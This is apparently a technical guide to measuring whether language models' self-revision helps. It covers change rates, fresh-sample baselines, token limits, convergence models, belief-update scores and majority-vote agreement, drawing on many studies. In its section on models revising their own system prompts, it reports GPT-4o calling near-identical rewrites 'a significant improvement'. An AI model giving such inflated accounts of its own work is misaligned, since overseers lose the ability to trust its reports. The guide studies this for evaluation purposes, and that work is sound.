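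The simplest control for revision is to ask the original question again with the same settings, without showing the first answer or asking for a review. If this fresh run changes 12% of the answers and revision changes 13%, the number of changes is no evidence that the review did anything. If revision changes 30%, the prompt has an effect, which may be good or bad. Subtracting one rate from the other can mislead, because a model that can see its earlier answer may be more likely to repeat it, and revision can then produce fewer changes than a fresh run. It also helps to repeat the revision step from the same first answers, to see how much the revised answers depend on chance.

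One repetition is not enough. In three repeats of the comparison by Xu and colleagues, 7.5%, 8.0% and 4.5% of the verdicts changed. For another statistic, the estimated false-positive rate was zero from a single pair of untrained runs but 5.8% from 110 pairs.

Xu and colleagues addressed this by drawing 128 answers per problem and counting a problem as gained or lost only when the share of right answers moved clearly across one half. By this measure, the same two runs showed one loss and no gains. The measure needs an answer key, but an evaluator without one can do something similar by sampling several answers per problem in each run and comparing the most common ones.

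### Whether both replies had enough room

A token limit can change a model's answer as well as whether the extractor can read it. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked small open models multiple-choice questions and challenged every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could reply freely up to a set token limit, and Lee then read its final answer from the probabilities it assigned to the four letters. This method always produces an answer, so unreadable replies can't explain the results. The break-even accuracies below follow from Lee's rates.

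| Model and benchmark | Reply limit (tokens) | Initial accuracy | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Break-even accuracy | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | 59.4% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | 76.1% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | 62.6% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | 77.4% | +3.8 |
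| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 21.3% | 85.5% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | 93.2% | +3.9 |

The longer limit mainly raised the recovery rate. On MMLU, Qwen3-4B's initial accuracy was above the break-even point with short replies and below it with long ones. An evaluator who allowed only 96 tokens would have concluded that the challenge was useless or slightly harmful.

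Two features of the design limit what the experiment can show about self-correction. As in the FlipFlop experiment, the challenge expresses doubt. The first answer also involved no written reasoning, because Lee read it from the letter probabilities immediately after the question. The model could first work through the problem in its second reply, which had 1,024 tokens. The experiment did not include a fresh attempt of the same length, which might have gained just as much. A fair test of revision would allow as much reasoning for the first answer as for the second.

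Replies can still be cut off under a generous token limit. At 1,024 tokens, 6% of Qwen3-4B's replies to the MMLU challenge were incomplete. In those cases the model abandoned 38.7% of its right answers, compared with 12.4% when it finished. Harder questions probably lead to longer replies, so the limit may not explain the whole difference.

Applying the same length limit to both sets of replies is also unfair if one set is much longer. In Xu and colleagues' study, a model trained on the output of a wordier one began to write longer replies, and the share that hit the limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. As a result, the most effective training method appeared to be the most destructive. A prompt that asks for a detailed critique could also cause more revised answers to hit the limit.

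A token limit can cut off both passes, as Zhang found with Phi-4-reasoning-plus. On the 1,319 GSM8K problems, the model went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216 after revision, with 27 answers repaired and 31 spoiled. But 650 of the first reasoning traces and 546 of the revised ones reached the limit of 1,024 tokens before the model had finished, and the software then prompted it for a final answer anyway. The loss of four answers is therefore not evidence that the model would do worse after reconsidering a complete solution. An evaluator can detect this problem without an answer key by counting the replies that reach the limit on each pass.

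### The prompt, and the rule that picks the final answer

Revision prompts differ in how strongly they push a model to keep or change its answer, as Yang and colleagues found with Llama-3-8B. Zhang compared five prompts on BoolQ while holding the first answers of eleven models fixed, so differences in results between the prompts can't come from different first answers. One prompt, meant to be neutral, asked the model to double-check its answer and keep it unless the passage clearly contradicted it. Two others pressed the model to keep its answer, and two pressed it to change.

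All five prompts lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. More forceful instructions to change the answer added more errors than corrections. Someone who tested only one prompt might attribute an effect of its wording to the model. The comparison covers a single benchmark and has no uncertainty estimates, and even its neutral prompt leans towards keeping the answer. Using the same first answers for every prompt is still the right design, and it takes less compute than generating a new set for each.

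Wording can also affect a score through the length of the reply. Chen and colleagues tried three review prompts with Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU. The net change was +10.5 points with the standard wording and +11.0 with a terse one, but −1.0 with a longer instruction to work through every option again. The content change stayed between −0.5 and zero. The long instruction made more replies reach the length limit before they were finished.

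After the second reply, the software needs a rule for choosing the final answer, and this rule can determine the result. In Zhang's study, OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers on GSM8K both before and after revision, with no wrong answers corrected and no right ones spoiled. The revision prompt told the model to write KEEP or CHANGE, and the software applied its decision. The model explicitly chose to keep its answer in 869 cases, and the software kept it by default in another 432. Those 432 unchanged answers don't show what the model concluded, so they aren't evidence that it is stable.

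In separate checks, Zhang scored the same revision once under the rule and once by taking the model's second answer directly. Qwen2.5-32B began at 37.9% on GSM8K, then scored 37.1% under the rule and 0.0% without it. The zero almost certainly reflects formatting, since the software classified 664 of the 1,319 replies as failed changes. An evaluator should store the model's decision, the second answer it wrote and the answer the system finally used, because the change rate can differ a great deal depending on which of these is used to calculate it.

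Where the first answer appears in the conversation also matters. Chat models receive text labelled as the user's message, a tool's output or the model's own earlier words. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026; a different Chen) inserted a wrong claim into a model's reasoning and asked it to audit its work. In some conditions, they also repeated the identical claim as a user message, a tool result or an entry in the system's memory. They tested 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each.

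Repeating the claim under an outside label made the models much more likely to name and reject it. Ten of the 12 combinations had a significant increase, and the largest in each of those ten ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Adding a second copy inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 points in the one combination where the researchers tried it, so repetition alone does not explain the effect.

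Final accuracy hardly improved, and none of the eight changes in it was statistically significant. On arithmetic, the two models in the 70-billion-parameter class already had 70% to 77% accuracy when the claim appeared only in their own reasoning, although they explicitly rejected it in at most 17% of cases. They had often recalculated without mentioning the error. With the memory label, Llama-3.3-70B rejected the claim in 86.7% of cases but had its lowest final accuracy, 56.7%.

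Judging self-correction by whether the model admits a mistake would therefore be misleading. The experiment used only problems with inserted errors that the model had initially failed to flag, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. But they are a good reason to keep the first answer under the same label in every condition. If one prompt quotes it in a user message and another leaves it in the model's own turn, the comparison also tests the effect of that difference.

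### Whether a fresh attempt would do as well

A real gain over the first answer doesn't show that reviewing it helped, because the extra computation used for revision could account for the gain. Three rounds of Self-Refine, for example, require seven calls to the model. The simplest other way to use that computation is to ask the question several times, without revision, and take the most common answer. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared this baseline with seven methods, including Self-Refine and Reflexion, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

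Mirzaei generated 16 fresh answers to each question and calculated the accuracy of the most common answer for different numbers of samples. Plotting this baseline's accuracy against tokens generated made it possible to compare each method with the baseline at the same number of tokens, counting every critique and reflection. No method was reliably better than the baseline in any of the 36 comparisons. Methods were reliably worse in ten, all of which involved a model inspecting its own output. Only two of those ten results remained significant after a stricter correction for the number of comparisons, but the method scored below the baseline in all 18 comparisons of that kind. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion with compulsory retries were still 3.6 to 10.1 points below the baseline.

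The ordinary version of Reflexion retries only when the model marks its own answer wrong. The smallest model marked every answer correct, so the method never revised anything. It compared well with the baseline because it made only a single attempt, which used little compute. Counting how often the revision step runs would reveal this without any labels.

The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion about code repair. In Verma (2026), *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote programs for 378 tasks and had up to eight more attempts at each task where its program failed the tests. When the model saw its failed program and the test output, its success rate rose from 56.6% to 68.8%, an apparent gain of 12.2 points from repair. When it was simply asked again, with no mention of the failure, it reached 74.9%. In a placebo condition, the model saw its failed program with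 only a notice that it was wrong. It again reached 68.8%, so the test output added nothing measurable.

Verma attributes the difference to anchoring. Across the three model sizes, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous program when the model could see it, compared with 2% to 14% when it could not. The disadvantage shrank as the models improved and was no longer statistically significant at 7 billion parameters. The tests decided when to stop in every condition, so this was revision with a verifier, but the placebo is also useful for intrinsic revision. An evaluator can show the model its first answer and ask the question again without requesting a review, which separates the effect of seeing the old answer from the effect of the review.

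Fresh attempts don't always outperform revision. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B did better on GSM8K when it was shown its previous answer and told that the answer was wrong. At the smallest budget, it solved 39.9% of the problems this way, compared with 25.1% for repeated attempts. An 8-billion-parameter model gained nothing from the same hint. The hint came from the answer key, so the result does not carry over to intrinsic revision, but it suggests that larger models may make better use of an earlier attempt. Mirzaei's and Verma's models were all small, and neither result settles the question for current frontier models.

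Without a key, the evaluator can't tell whether the fresh answers or the revised ones are more accurate. Generating both with the same amount of compute and saving them is still worthwhile, because the evaluator can compare them if labels become available later. One of the fresh answers can also serve as the unchanged-model control. Taking the most common answer works only when answers are short enough to match, so essays and long reports need either a single fresh draft that uses similar compute or some way to choose among several.

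### Checklist

1. Read a sample of replies by hand and confirm that the extractor finds the answer the model gave.
2. Count unreadable answers and replies that hit the token limit, separately for each pass, and raise the limit if either count is more than a few per cent.
3. Give the first answer as much room to reason as the revised one.
4. Ask the original questions again several times without revision, at the same settings, and record the change rate.
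5. Use the same first answers, under the same message label, for every revision prompt.
6. Save the model's decision, its second answer and the answer the system used, and count how often revision ran.
7. Generate fresh answers at the same token cost as revision and keep them for later labelling.

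## Reading answer changes over one round and many

Once an evaluator has checked the extractor and measured how many answers change without revision, the change rate D is worth interpreting. On a task with one right answer per question, a changed answer can be a loss (right to wrong), a repair (wrong to right) or a swap of one wrong answer for another. If w is the share of initially wrong answers that revision swaps for different wrong ones, the change rate is

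D = ah + (1 − a)(r + w)

The net change in accuracy, Δ = (1 − a)r − ah, subtracts losses from repairs, while the change rate adds them. Suppose revision changes 150 of 1,000 answers, with 100 repairs, 30 losses and 20 swaps. The change rate is 15%, and accuracy rises by 7 points. With 30 repairs, 100 losses and the same 20 swaps, the change rate is still 15%, but accuracy falls by 7 points.

Real results are just as hard to interpret. In Zhang's runs on BoolQ, Olmo-3.1-32B changed about 4% of its answers and gained accuracy, while Llama-3.1-70B changed 8.6% and lost accuracy.

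### What the change rate can rule out

D limits the size of Δ but does not give its direction, so accuracy cannot rise or fall by more than D. Accuracy also cannot fall by more than a, because revision can only spoil correct answers, or rise by more than 1 − a, because revision can only fix wrong ones.

The limit on gains is in fact tighter. Whenever two answers to the same question differ, at least one of them is wrong, so the error rate before revision and the error rate after it must add up to at least D. Combining these limits gives

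−min(D, a) ≤ Δ ≤ min(D, 2(1 − a) − D)

If a model has 95% initial accuracy and a revision step changes 15% of its answers, accuracy must fall. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 were initially wrong and revision changes 150, so at least 100 of the changed answers were right. Accuracy falls by 5 points if revision corrects all 50 errors, and by 15 points if it changes only right answers. In general, a change rate above twice the initial error rate guarantees a loss.

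This conclusion requires no labels for the revised answers, but it does require a lower bound on the initial accuracy, for example from a small labelled sample. Without any labels, the evaluator learns only that the two error rates add up to at least D. If revision changes 30% of the answers, at least one of the two versions is wrong on 15% or more of the questions, but D doesn't show which. The same reasoning applies to the unchanged-model control. Two runs of one model should be about equally accurate, so if they differ on 12% of the questions, each is probably wrong on at least 6%.

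No such conclusion follows when the answers stay the same. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) bases a method for evaluating classifiers without labels on this asymmetry. Two experts who disagree on a test cannot both be fully correct, but complete agreement is compatible with any score. The method uses the counts of agreements and disagreements to work out which combinations of scores are possible. It can then raise an alarm when at least one of several model judges must have fallen below a minimum standard. A revision step with D = 0 could never trigger such an alarm, even if all its answers were wrong.

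The tighter limit also assumes that each question has only one right answer. But two different programs can pass the same tests, and two different clues can work in a word game. On such tasks, a high change rate may mean only that the model replaced good answers with other good ones, and the error rates need not add up to D.

### Repeated revision with constant rates

Some systems revise several times and feed each new answer into the next round. If r and h stay the same throughout, the accuracy after one more round follows from the accuracy after round t:

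aₜ₊₁ = aₜ(1 − h) + (1 − aₜ)r

Accuracy stops moving when aₜ₊₁ equals aₜ, which happens at L = r/(r + h). This is the break-even accuracy from the single-round case. Each round multiplies the distance to L by the same factor:

aₜ = L + (1 − r − h)ᵗ(a₀ − L)

The table uses the earlier example of r = 0.30 and h = 0.05, so the limit is 85.7% and each round leaves 65% of the remaining distance to it. The changes exclude switches from one wrong answer to another.

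| Round | Accuracy, starting at 50% | Answers changed | Accuracy, starting at 95% | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 17.5% | 91.8% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 70.6% | 14.4% | 89.6% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 75.9% | 12.3% | 88.3% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 81.6% | 10.2% | 86.8% | 8.2% |
| Limit | 85.7% | 8.6% | 85.7% | 8.6% |

The model keeps changing its answers even after accuracy levels off at its limit. Each round corrects 43 of every 1,000 answers and makes 43 others wrong, so accuracy stays the same while 8.6% of the answers switch between right and wrong. The round at which the system stops then affects which questions it gets right, but not how many.

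The table also suggests how to interpret the change rate without labels. Changes become rarer as the weak model improves and more common as the strong one gets worse. With constant rates, the change rate moves in the opposite direction to accuracy whenever revision is more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one (r + w > h). A falling change rate would then be a sign of rising accuracy, but only if the rates are in fact constant.

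In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same formula from the confidence level (1 − h) and critique score (r) of their earlier work. They used labels to calculate the rates from one round of revision, then compared the predicted curve with five actual rounds. The curves matched closely across eight models and eight datasets, though they did not test every combination. When they artificially set Llama-3-8B's initial accuracy to values from 0% to 100%, accuracy always moved towards the same level.

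Yang and colleagues call L an upper bound, which is misleading for a model that starts above it. In their own failure case, they asked Llama-3-8B "Are you sure?" on GSM8K, and its accuracy started above L and fell towards it. They suggest testing several prompts and choosing the one with the highest L, which is a good use of the formula but requires labels. Stopping rules based on an answer key make h zero, so L is 100% for any constant r above zero.

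In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025), He, Ramachandran and colleagues applied the two-state model to longer conversations by repeating a short follow-up such as "Think again" nine times. They estimated the rates on 80% of the questions and predicted accuracy on the rest. On MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, the predictions for the tenth turn under "Think again" were off by 0.4 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Repeating the question with no follow-up changed Gemini's accuracy by only 0.2 to 2.8 points, so the follow-ups probably caused most of the larger declines.

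The researchers' long-run figures deserve more caution. Under "Are you sure?", Gemini's accuracy started at 41.4% and fell no lower than 36.4% in ten turns, but the formula gives a limit of 25.8%. The researchers therefore did not observe most of the predicted decline.

A rise towards the limit can be equally hard to interpret. On the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4.1-nano rose from about 10% to 12% over the conversation, and He and colleagues suggest that random switching may explain it. A model that guesses afresh among five options in every round has r = 0.2 and h = 0.8, so its accuracy moves to 20% from any starting point.

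### Why the rates are unlikely to stay constant

The rates r and h are averages over questions, and revision changes which questions are in each average. Suppose half the questions are easy for the model and half are hard, with constant rates within each half.

| | Easy half | Hard half | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate in round 1 | 80% | 5% | 14.4% |
| Harm rate in round 1 | 2% | 30% | 9.0% |
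| Initial accuracy | 90.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| After round 1 | 96.2% | 24.5% | 60.4% |
| After round 2 | 97.3% | 20.9% | 59.1% |
| Limit | 97.6% | 14.3% | 55.9% |

Accuracy rises slightly in the first round and falls from the second round onwards, although the formula with the pooled rates would forecast a further rise to 61.5%. The first round repairs most of the easy errors, so about 95% of the remaining errors are hard and the overall recovery rate drops from 14.4% to 8.6%. The harm rate also falls, but by less.

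Yang and colleagues begin with separate rates for each question and then treat the averages as constant. They checked that assumption directly only with Llama-3-8B, for which both rates stayed nearly level. Reitich's arithmetic experiment gives a reason not to assume the same elsewhere, because pooled rates predicted poorly after the mix of problems changed. Rahmani and colleagues saw a pattern closer to the two-group example, in which free answers improved early and got worse later as the models edited too much or drifted from the question.

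Treating all wrong answers alike is another simplification, since a near miss is probably easier to correct than a misunderstanding of the question. Conversation history may matter too. Yang and colleagues gave the model only its latest answer, but a chat model that has been asked "Are you sure?" eight times may respond differently the ninth time.

Some later work models questions individually, as *MarkovScale* (2026) does by giving each question its own initial probability of a right answer. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) reports that on some very hard problems, revision was more likely to spoil a right answer than to repair a wrong one, so the limit is below 50%. A majority vote over several independent chains of revisions could still be right, because the wrong chains ended at different answers.

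The change rate can also fall because answers settle without improving further. *SanSi* (2026) describes a looped model, which passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly and can give an answer after each pass. Its answers changed on 29.2% of answerable items between the first and second loops, 14.9% between the second and third, and 2.3% between the seventh and eighth. Every step up to the fifth loop fixed more answers than it broke. The last two steps changed the fewest answers and fixed about as many as they broke. The same pattern of fewer changes and no further gain could occur in prompted revision, although looping is a different process and this model was trained to answer at every loop.

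### Convergence, oscillation and overshoot

*CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) describes these patterns in self-correction using three terms from the engineering of feedback systems, such as thermostats. Convergence means the process settles, oscillation means it moves back and forth between versions, and overshoot means a correction damages something that was right.

Only some of these can be observed without labels:

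| Pattern | Observable without labels | Requires labels |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | The answer stays the same from round to round | Whether the settled answer is right, and whether accuracy has levelled off |
| Oscillation | The answer returns to an earlier version after leaving it | Which of the versions is right, if any |
| Overshoot | A detector's estimate of the error rises | Whether a right answer became wrong |

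Wu and colleagues define all three rates without using labels. Their oscillation rate is the share of tasks on which an answer matches the one from two rounds earlier but differs from the one in between. The other two rates use an error score between 0 and 1 that combines disagreement among five fresh samples (weighted 0.4), the model's lowest stated confidence in any step (0.35) and the model's own check that each step follows from the last (0.25). A task counts as converged if its score changes by less than 0.05 between the last two rounds, and as an overshoot if its score rises by more than 0.1 in any round.

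In one of their examples, a shop takes 20% off a price and then another 15% off the reduced price, and the model adds the two to get 35%. Three of five samples agree, the model states 35% confidence in the faulty step, and the logic check fails. The score is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 1, or about 0.64. A targeted prompt then leads the model to the right answer, 32%. But if the next answer had also scored 0.64, the task would have counted as converged, because the formula measures only how much the score changes, not how high it is.

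Wu and colleagues compared five correction methods on 440 tasks, most of them containing a planted error. A plain request to reconsider had an overshoot rate of 22.7% and an oscillation rate of 14.5%, compared with 8.2% and 3.6% for their own method. The five methods ranked in the same order by final accuracy as by each of the three rates, which is some evidence that the rates are useful. However, their method uses the same error score to decide when to stop and when to restore an earlier answer, so it partly selects for good results on these measures. Their formula defines the 22.7% as the share of tasks on which the detector's error score rose at some point, but they interpret it as the share of corrections that made the output worse. Some of the rises were probably false alarms, since the score had a correlation of 0.71 with human judgements of how serious an error was on a sample of 100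 tasks.

Oscillation is the most useful of the three without labels. If a question has one right answer and the model alternates between two answers, it is wrong at least every other round. An evaluator who sees this on 10% of the questions knows the model has not reliably solved them. The final answer to each also depends on whether the system stops after an odd or even number of rounds.

It is less clear how often oscillation reflects real reconsideration. *On the Intersection of Self-Correction and Trust in Language Models* (2023) reports that more than half of the answers switched between right and wrong at the first correction step, compared with 37% for random choices. Some right answers became wrong and then right again a step later. The paper concludes that the model tended simply to flip its response when prompted. It also tracks cumulative accuracy, which appears to count a question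 as correct once any answer so far has been right. Random choice had the lowest accuracy at individual steps, but by this cumulative measure it overtook one self-correction setting within five steps. The measure is useful only if something can identify the right answer in the sequence, which intrinsic revision cannot guarantee.

### When the model stops changing

Many revision loops end when the model says that nothing more needs fixing, but this is not necessarily a sign of success. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that stopping depends heavily on the model. In its experiment, models revised system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, rather than answers to questions. Each model started with an empty prompt and could draft a new version, test it in conversations, and then adopt it or declare that the process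 had converged.

Six models each had nine runs. In three they were told to do whatever they liked, in three to make themselves happier, and in three to make themselves better. A run could normally have up to 20 versions.

| Model | Runs that declared convergence | Average final version | Test conversations per version | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 2.8 | 14.1 | 71.6% |
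| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 3.0 | 18.4 | 68.2% |
| Grok-4 | 67% | 12.6 | 5.0 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 13.7 | 2.7 | 15.8% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 22% | 17.7 | 5.3 | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 18.0 | 2.8 | 3.6% |

Both Claude models always stopped, usually within a few versions. GPT-4o stopped in one of nine runs, and when Stroganov extended one of the other runs, it reached version 101 without declaring convergence. Convergence also depended on the instruction. Across all models, 83% of free-choice runs converged, compared with 39% of runs with an instruction to improve. GPT-5.1 always stopped when given a free choice and never when told to make itself happier.

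The amount of editing was also a poor guide. GPT-4o kept replacing much of its wording. At version 50, for example, it kept the same eight sections and changed mainly labels and adjectives, but described the result as a significant improvement. In a blind comparison, a judge found no reliable difference between the answers produced before and after any of the 20 GPT-4o changes tested. Grok-4's prompts became almost identical from one version to the next in most of its improvement runs, but it never declared convergence in those runs. One change added "health literacy" to a list. A rule based on text similarity would have stopped Grok-4 early and left GPT-4o running.

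Each model had only nine runs, so the middle percentages are rough, though the gap between nine out of nine and one out of nine is hard to attribute to chance. A system prompt has no single right version, so the experiment can't show whether the models stopped at the right time. The Claude models tested each version far more than GPT-4o did, so their decisions to stop may have been better informed. But the models chose their own tests and the standard for passing them.

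The experiments on ordinary questions show more directly that a model can stop changing its answers when they are still wrong. Mirzaei's smallest model never revised its wrong answers, and the models in Rahmani and colleagues' multiple-choice tests kept most of theirs.

*False Fixed Points* (Okutomi, 2025) studies why a wrong answer might be as stable as a right one. A false fixed point is a confident wrong answer that survives small disturbances. If errors were fragile, an evaluator could find them by disturbing the model slightly and seeing which answers changed. Okutomi added random noise to the numerical representation of factual yes-or-no questions and measured how far the internal states of three small models shifted. The shift was only 2.2% larger for confident wrong answers than for confident right ones in Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.4% larger in Qwen2.5-7B. It was 6.1% larger in a DeepSeek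 model, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out a meaningful gap. A prompt asking for self-criticism made the internal states more stable overall but did not selectively repair the wrong answers.

The result is a reason not to assume that errors are fragile, but the experiment measured internal movement under noise, so it doesn't show how many errors survive revision. It may also understate the difference, because Okutomi appears to have sorted the questions by GPT-4.1-mini's answers and confidence but measured stability in the three other models, which may not have been wrong on the same questions.

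### Whether belief updates are predictable

The change rate records only whether an answer changed. If a model expresses a probability, an evaluator can also measure how far and in which direction each revision moved it. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses these measurements to test for a fault without labels.

Their test comes from a property of rational belief. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely, and who already knows that further thought will probably raise this to 80%, should raise the estimate now. Later evidence may move it up or down, but on average the expected movement from any starting belief is zero. Probability theorists call a sequence with this property a martingale. He and colleagues take a set of yes-or-no questions, record the belief b before and after reasoning, and fit a straight line:

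b(after) − b(before) = β₀ + M · b(before) + error

The slope M, called the Martingale Score, is the covariance between the change in belief and the initial belief, divided by the variance of the initial belief. A positive score means beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. If M is 0.1, a belief that starts at 80% moves on average 4 points further upwards than one that starts at 40%.

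The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, debates from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and predictions of whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper. With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and domain had a positive score. The score averaged 0.037 per reasoning step for forecasting and 0.103 for the Reddit debates. Entrenchment was lower overall when two copies of a model argued opposite sides instead.

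To test whether the Martingale Score tracks accuracy, He and colleagues compared its absolute value with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, and lower is better. On forecasting questions, setups with more predictable updates had worse Brier scores. The fitted Brier score was slightly below 0.25 at a Martingale Score of zero and above 0.25 at 0.04. They did not demonstrate the relationship for paper reviews, possibly because acceptance decisions are noisy labels, and they could not test it on the Reddit debates, which have no right answers.

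Changing the prompt produced a similar pattern. One prompt told the model to argue only for its existing view, and another told it to consider that it might be wrong. The first should produce higher scores than the second, and it did in forecasting, but not consistently in the other two domains. The evidence that the score is a proxy for accuracy therefore comes from forecasting, which is also where entrenchment was mildest.

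Even there, a good score does not mean that revision helped. A model that never changes its beliefs has no updates to predict and scores exactly zero, and one that changes them at random scores zero on average. A bad score can also accompany an improvement. Suppose an underconfident model assigns 70% probability to claims that are true 90% of the time, and 30% to claims that are true 10% of the time. If reasoning moves these estimates to 90% and 10%, the Martingale Score is 1, an extreme violation, while the Brier score improves from 0.13 to 0.09. Predictable updates show that the initial or later beliefs were faulty, but they don't identify which ones.

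Measuring belief adds further uncertainty. GPT-4o estimated how likely the claim was at each step from the models' reasoning, as the models did not report probabilities themselves, so the score partly reflects how persuasive GPT-4o found the text. Its estimates agreed fairly well with those of two people (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72), but each person rated 20 or fewer problems. Random errors in the initial estimate can also hide entrenchment. They lower the score because a belief recorded too high at first will tend to appear to fall.

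He et al. scored steps within a line of reasoning and turns in a debate, but did not score revisions of finished answers. To use the method for self-correction, an evaluator would need a set of yes-or-no claims and a probability for each claim before and after review. The result would describe the revision procedure as a whole, since a slope fitted across many questions cannot show which individual revisions to accept.

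## Using agreement between samples and between models

A change rate compares one answer before revision with one answer after it. By collecting several answers to each question before and after revision, an evaluator can also measure how strongly the model favours one answer and whether revision strengthens that preference. Many systems treat agreement between repeated samples from one model, or between different models, as a sign of correctness.

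### The majority answer as a substitute key

An evaluator can measure agreement before and after revision in four steps:

1. Ask the original question several times at a temperature above zero, so that the answers can differ, and count equivalent forms as one answer.
2. Find the most common answer. Its share of the samples is the agreement for that question.
3. Have the model revise each sample separately, then find the most common revised answer and its share.
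4. Average the shares over all questions, once for the first answers and once for the revised ones.

Both averages need the same number of samples per question, because small samples inflate agreement. If a model splits evenly between two answers and the evaluator draws only two samples, agreement is 100% half the time and 50% otherwise, so it averages 75% rather than the true 50%. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) prove in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* that this bias is always upward and that counting matching pairs of samples avoids it.

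The most common answer can also stand in for the missing key. The evaluator marks an answer as right if it matches the majority, then calculates harm and recovery rates as usual. Whether this works depends on how the errors fall. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and the evaluator draws two samples per question:

| How the errors fall | Chance that the samples agree | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
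|---|---|---|
| Independently, spread evenly over eight wrong answers | 38% | 95% |
| Independently, always on one wrong answer | 52% | 69% |
| On the same 40% of questions every time, always on one wrong answer | 100% | 60% |

When samples make errors independently, two of them rarely make the same mistake by chance, so agreement is strong evidence that an answer is correct. Agreement is no evidence if the samples always share the same errors. Drawing samples separately does not guarantee independent errors, because they all come from the same model. If that model is prone to a particular wrong answer to a question, most of its samples will give that answer.

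Khanbayov and Kurban turn this into a condition. If no single wrong answer makes up more than half of a model's errors on a question, none can make up more than half of all the samples, so agreement above 50%, measured over enough samples, would guarantee that the majority answer is right. More generally, if the most common wrong answer makes up at most 1/L of the errors, the threshold is 1/L. They estimated L for three vision-language models answering questions about charts. Where the majority was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, which puts the threshold at 67% to 75%. Half of those cases had more concentrated errors and would need a higher threshold. Estimating L also requires an answer key, so an evaluator would have to measure it on a similar labelled task.

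Revision can itself concentrate the errors. In this example, a model answers one question five times and then revises each answer:

| | First answers | Revised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 12, 12, 12, 15, 18 | 15, 15, 15, 15, 15 |
| Agreement | 60% | 100% |
| Match with the revised majority (15) | 20% | 100% |
| Match with the first majority (12) | 60% | 0% |
| Accuracy if 12 is right | 60% | 0% |
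| Accuracy if 15 is right | 20% | 100% |

If the right answer is 12, revision has made every right answer wrong, even though agreement has risen to 100% and the revised answers score perfectly against their own majority. If the right answer is 15, revision has corrected every wrong answer, but the first four rows are the same. Using the majority answer from before revision as the key would reveal the damage in the first case but count the corrections as damage in the second.

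The risk grows when someone optimises for agreement. Khanbayov and Kurban fine-tuned a model on its own majority answers to questions about charts, and accuracy fell in all five runs, although earlier work on natural images had reported gains from the same idea. Choosing the revision prompt that produces the most agreement is a milder form of this optimisation.

### How often high agreement is wrong

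*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is the largest test of agreement within a single model. It analyzes 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Each entry consists of 50 answers from one model to one question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

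Agreement and the correctness of the majority answer had a positive rank correlation in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but it was never strong. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. The difference between the benchmarks makes sense, since errors on AIME have many more wrong answers to scatter over. On GPQA, high agreement was often wrong:

| Model | Average agreement | Majority answer right | Entries with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those entries |
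|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 76% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82% | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, step-by-step prompt | 79% | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 77% | 48% |

The second and fourth rows cover the same questions. GPT-4.1 agreed with itself more than the smaller model did, but its majority answers were slightly less accurate. Someone choosing between the two models by agreement would have picked the less accurate one, and the same could happen when choosing between first and revised answers. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every participant who asked, so these errors did not come from a single run or prompt.

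GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and it answered these questions without a step-by-step prompt. Such a prompt reduced GPT-4.1-mini's error rate when agreement was high from 39% to 28% on another set of questions. Ding did not test models trained to reason, which may do better. Some GPQA questions also appear to be ambiguous or wrongly labelled, which would make the models look worse than they are.

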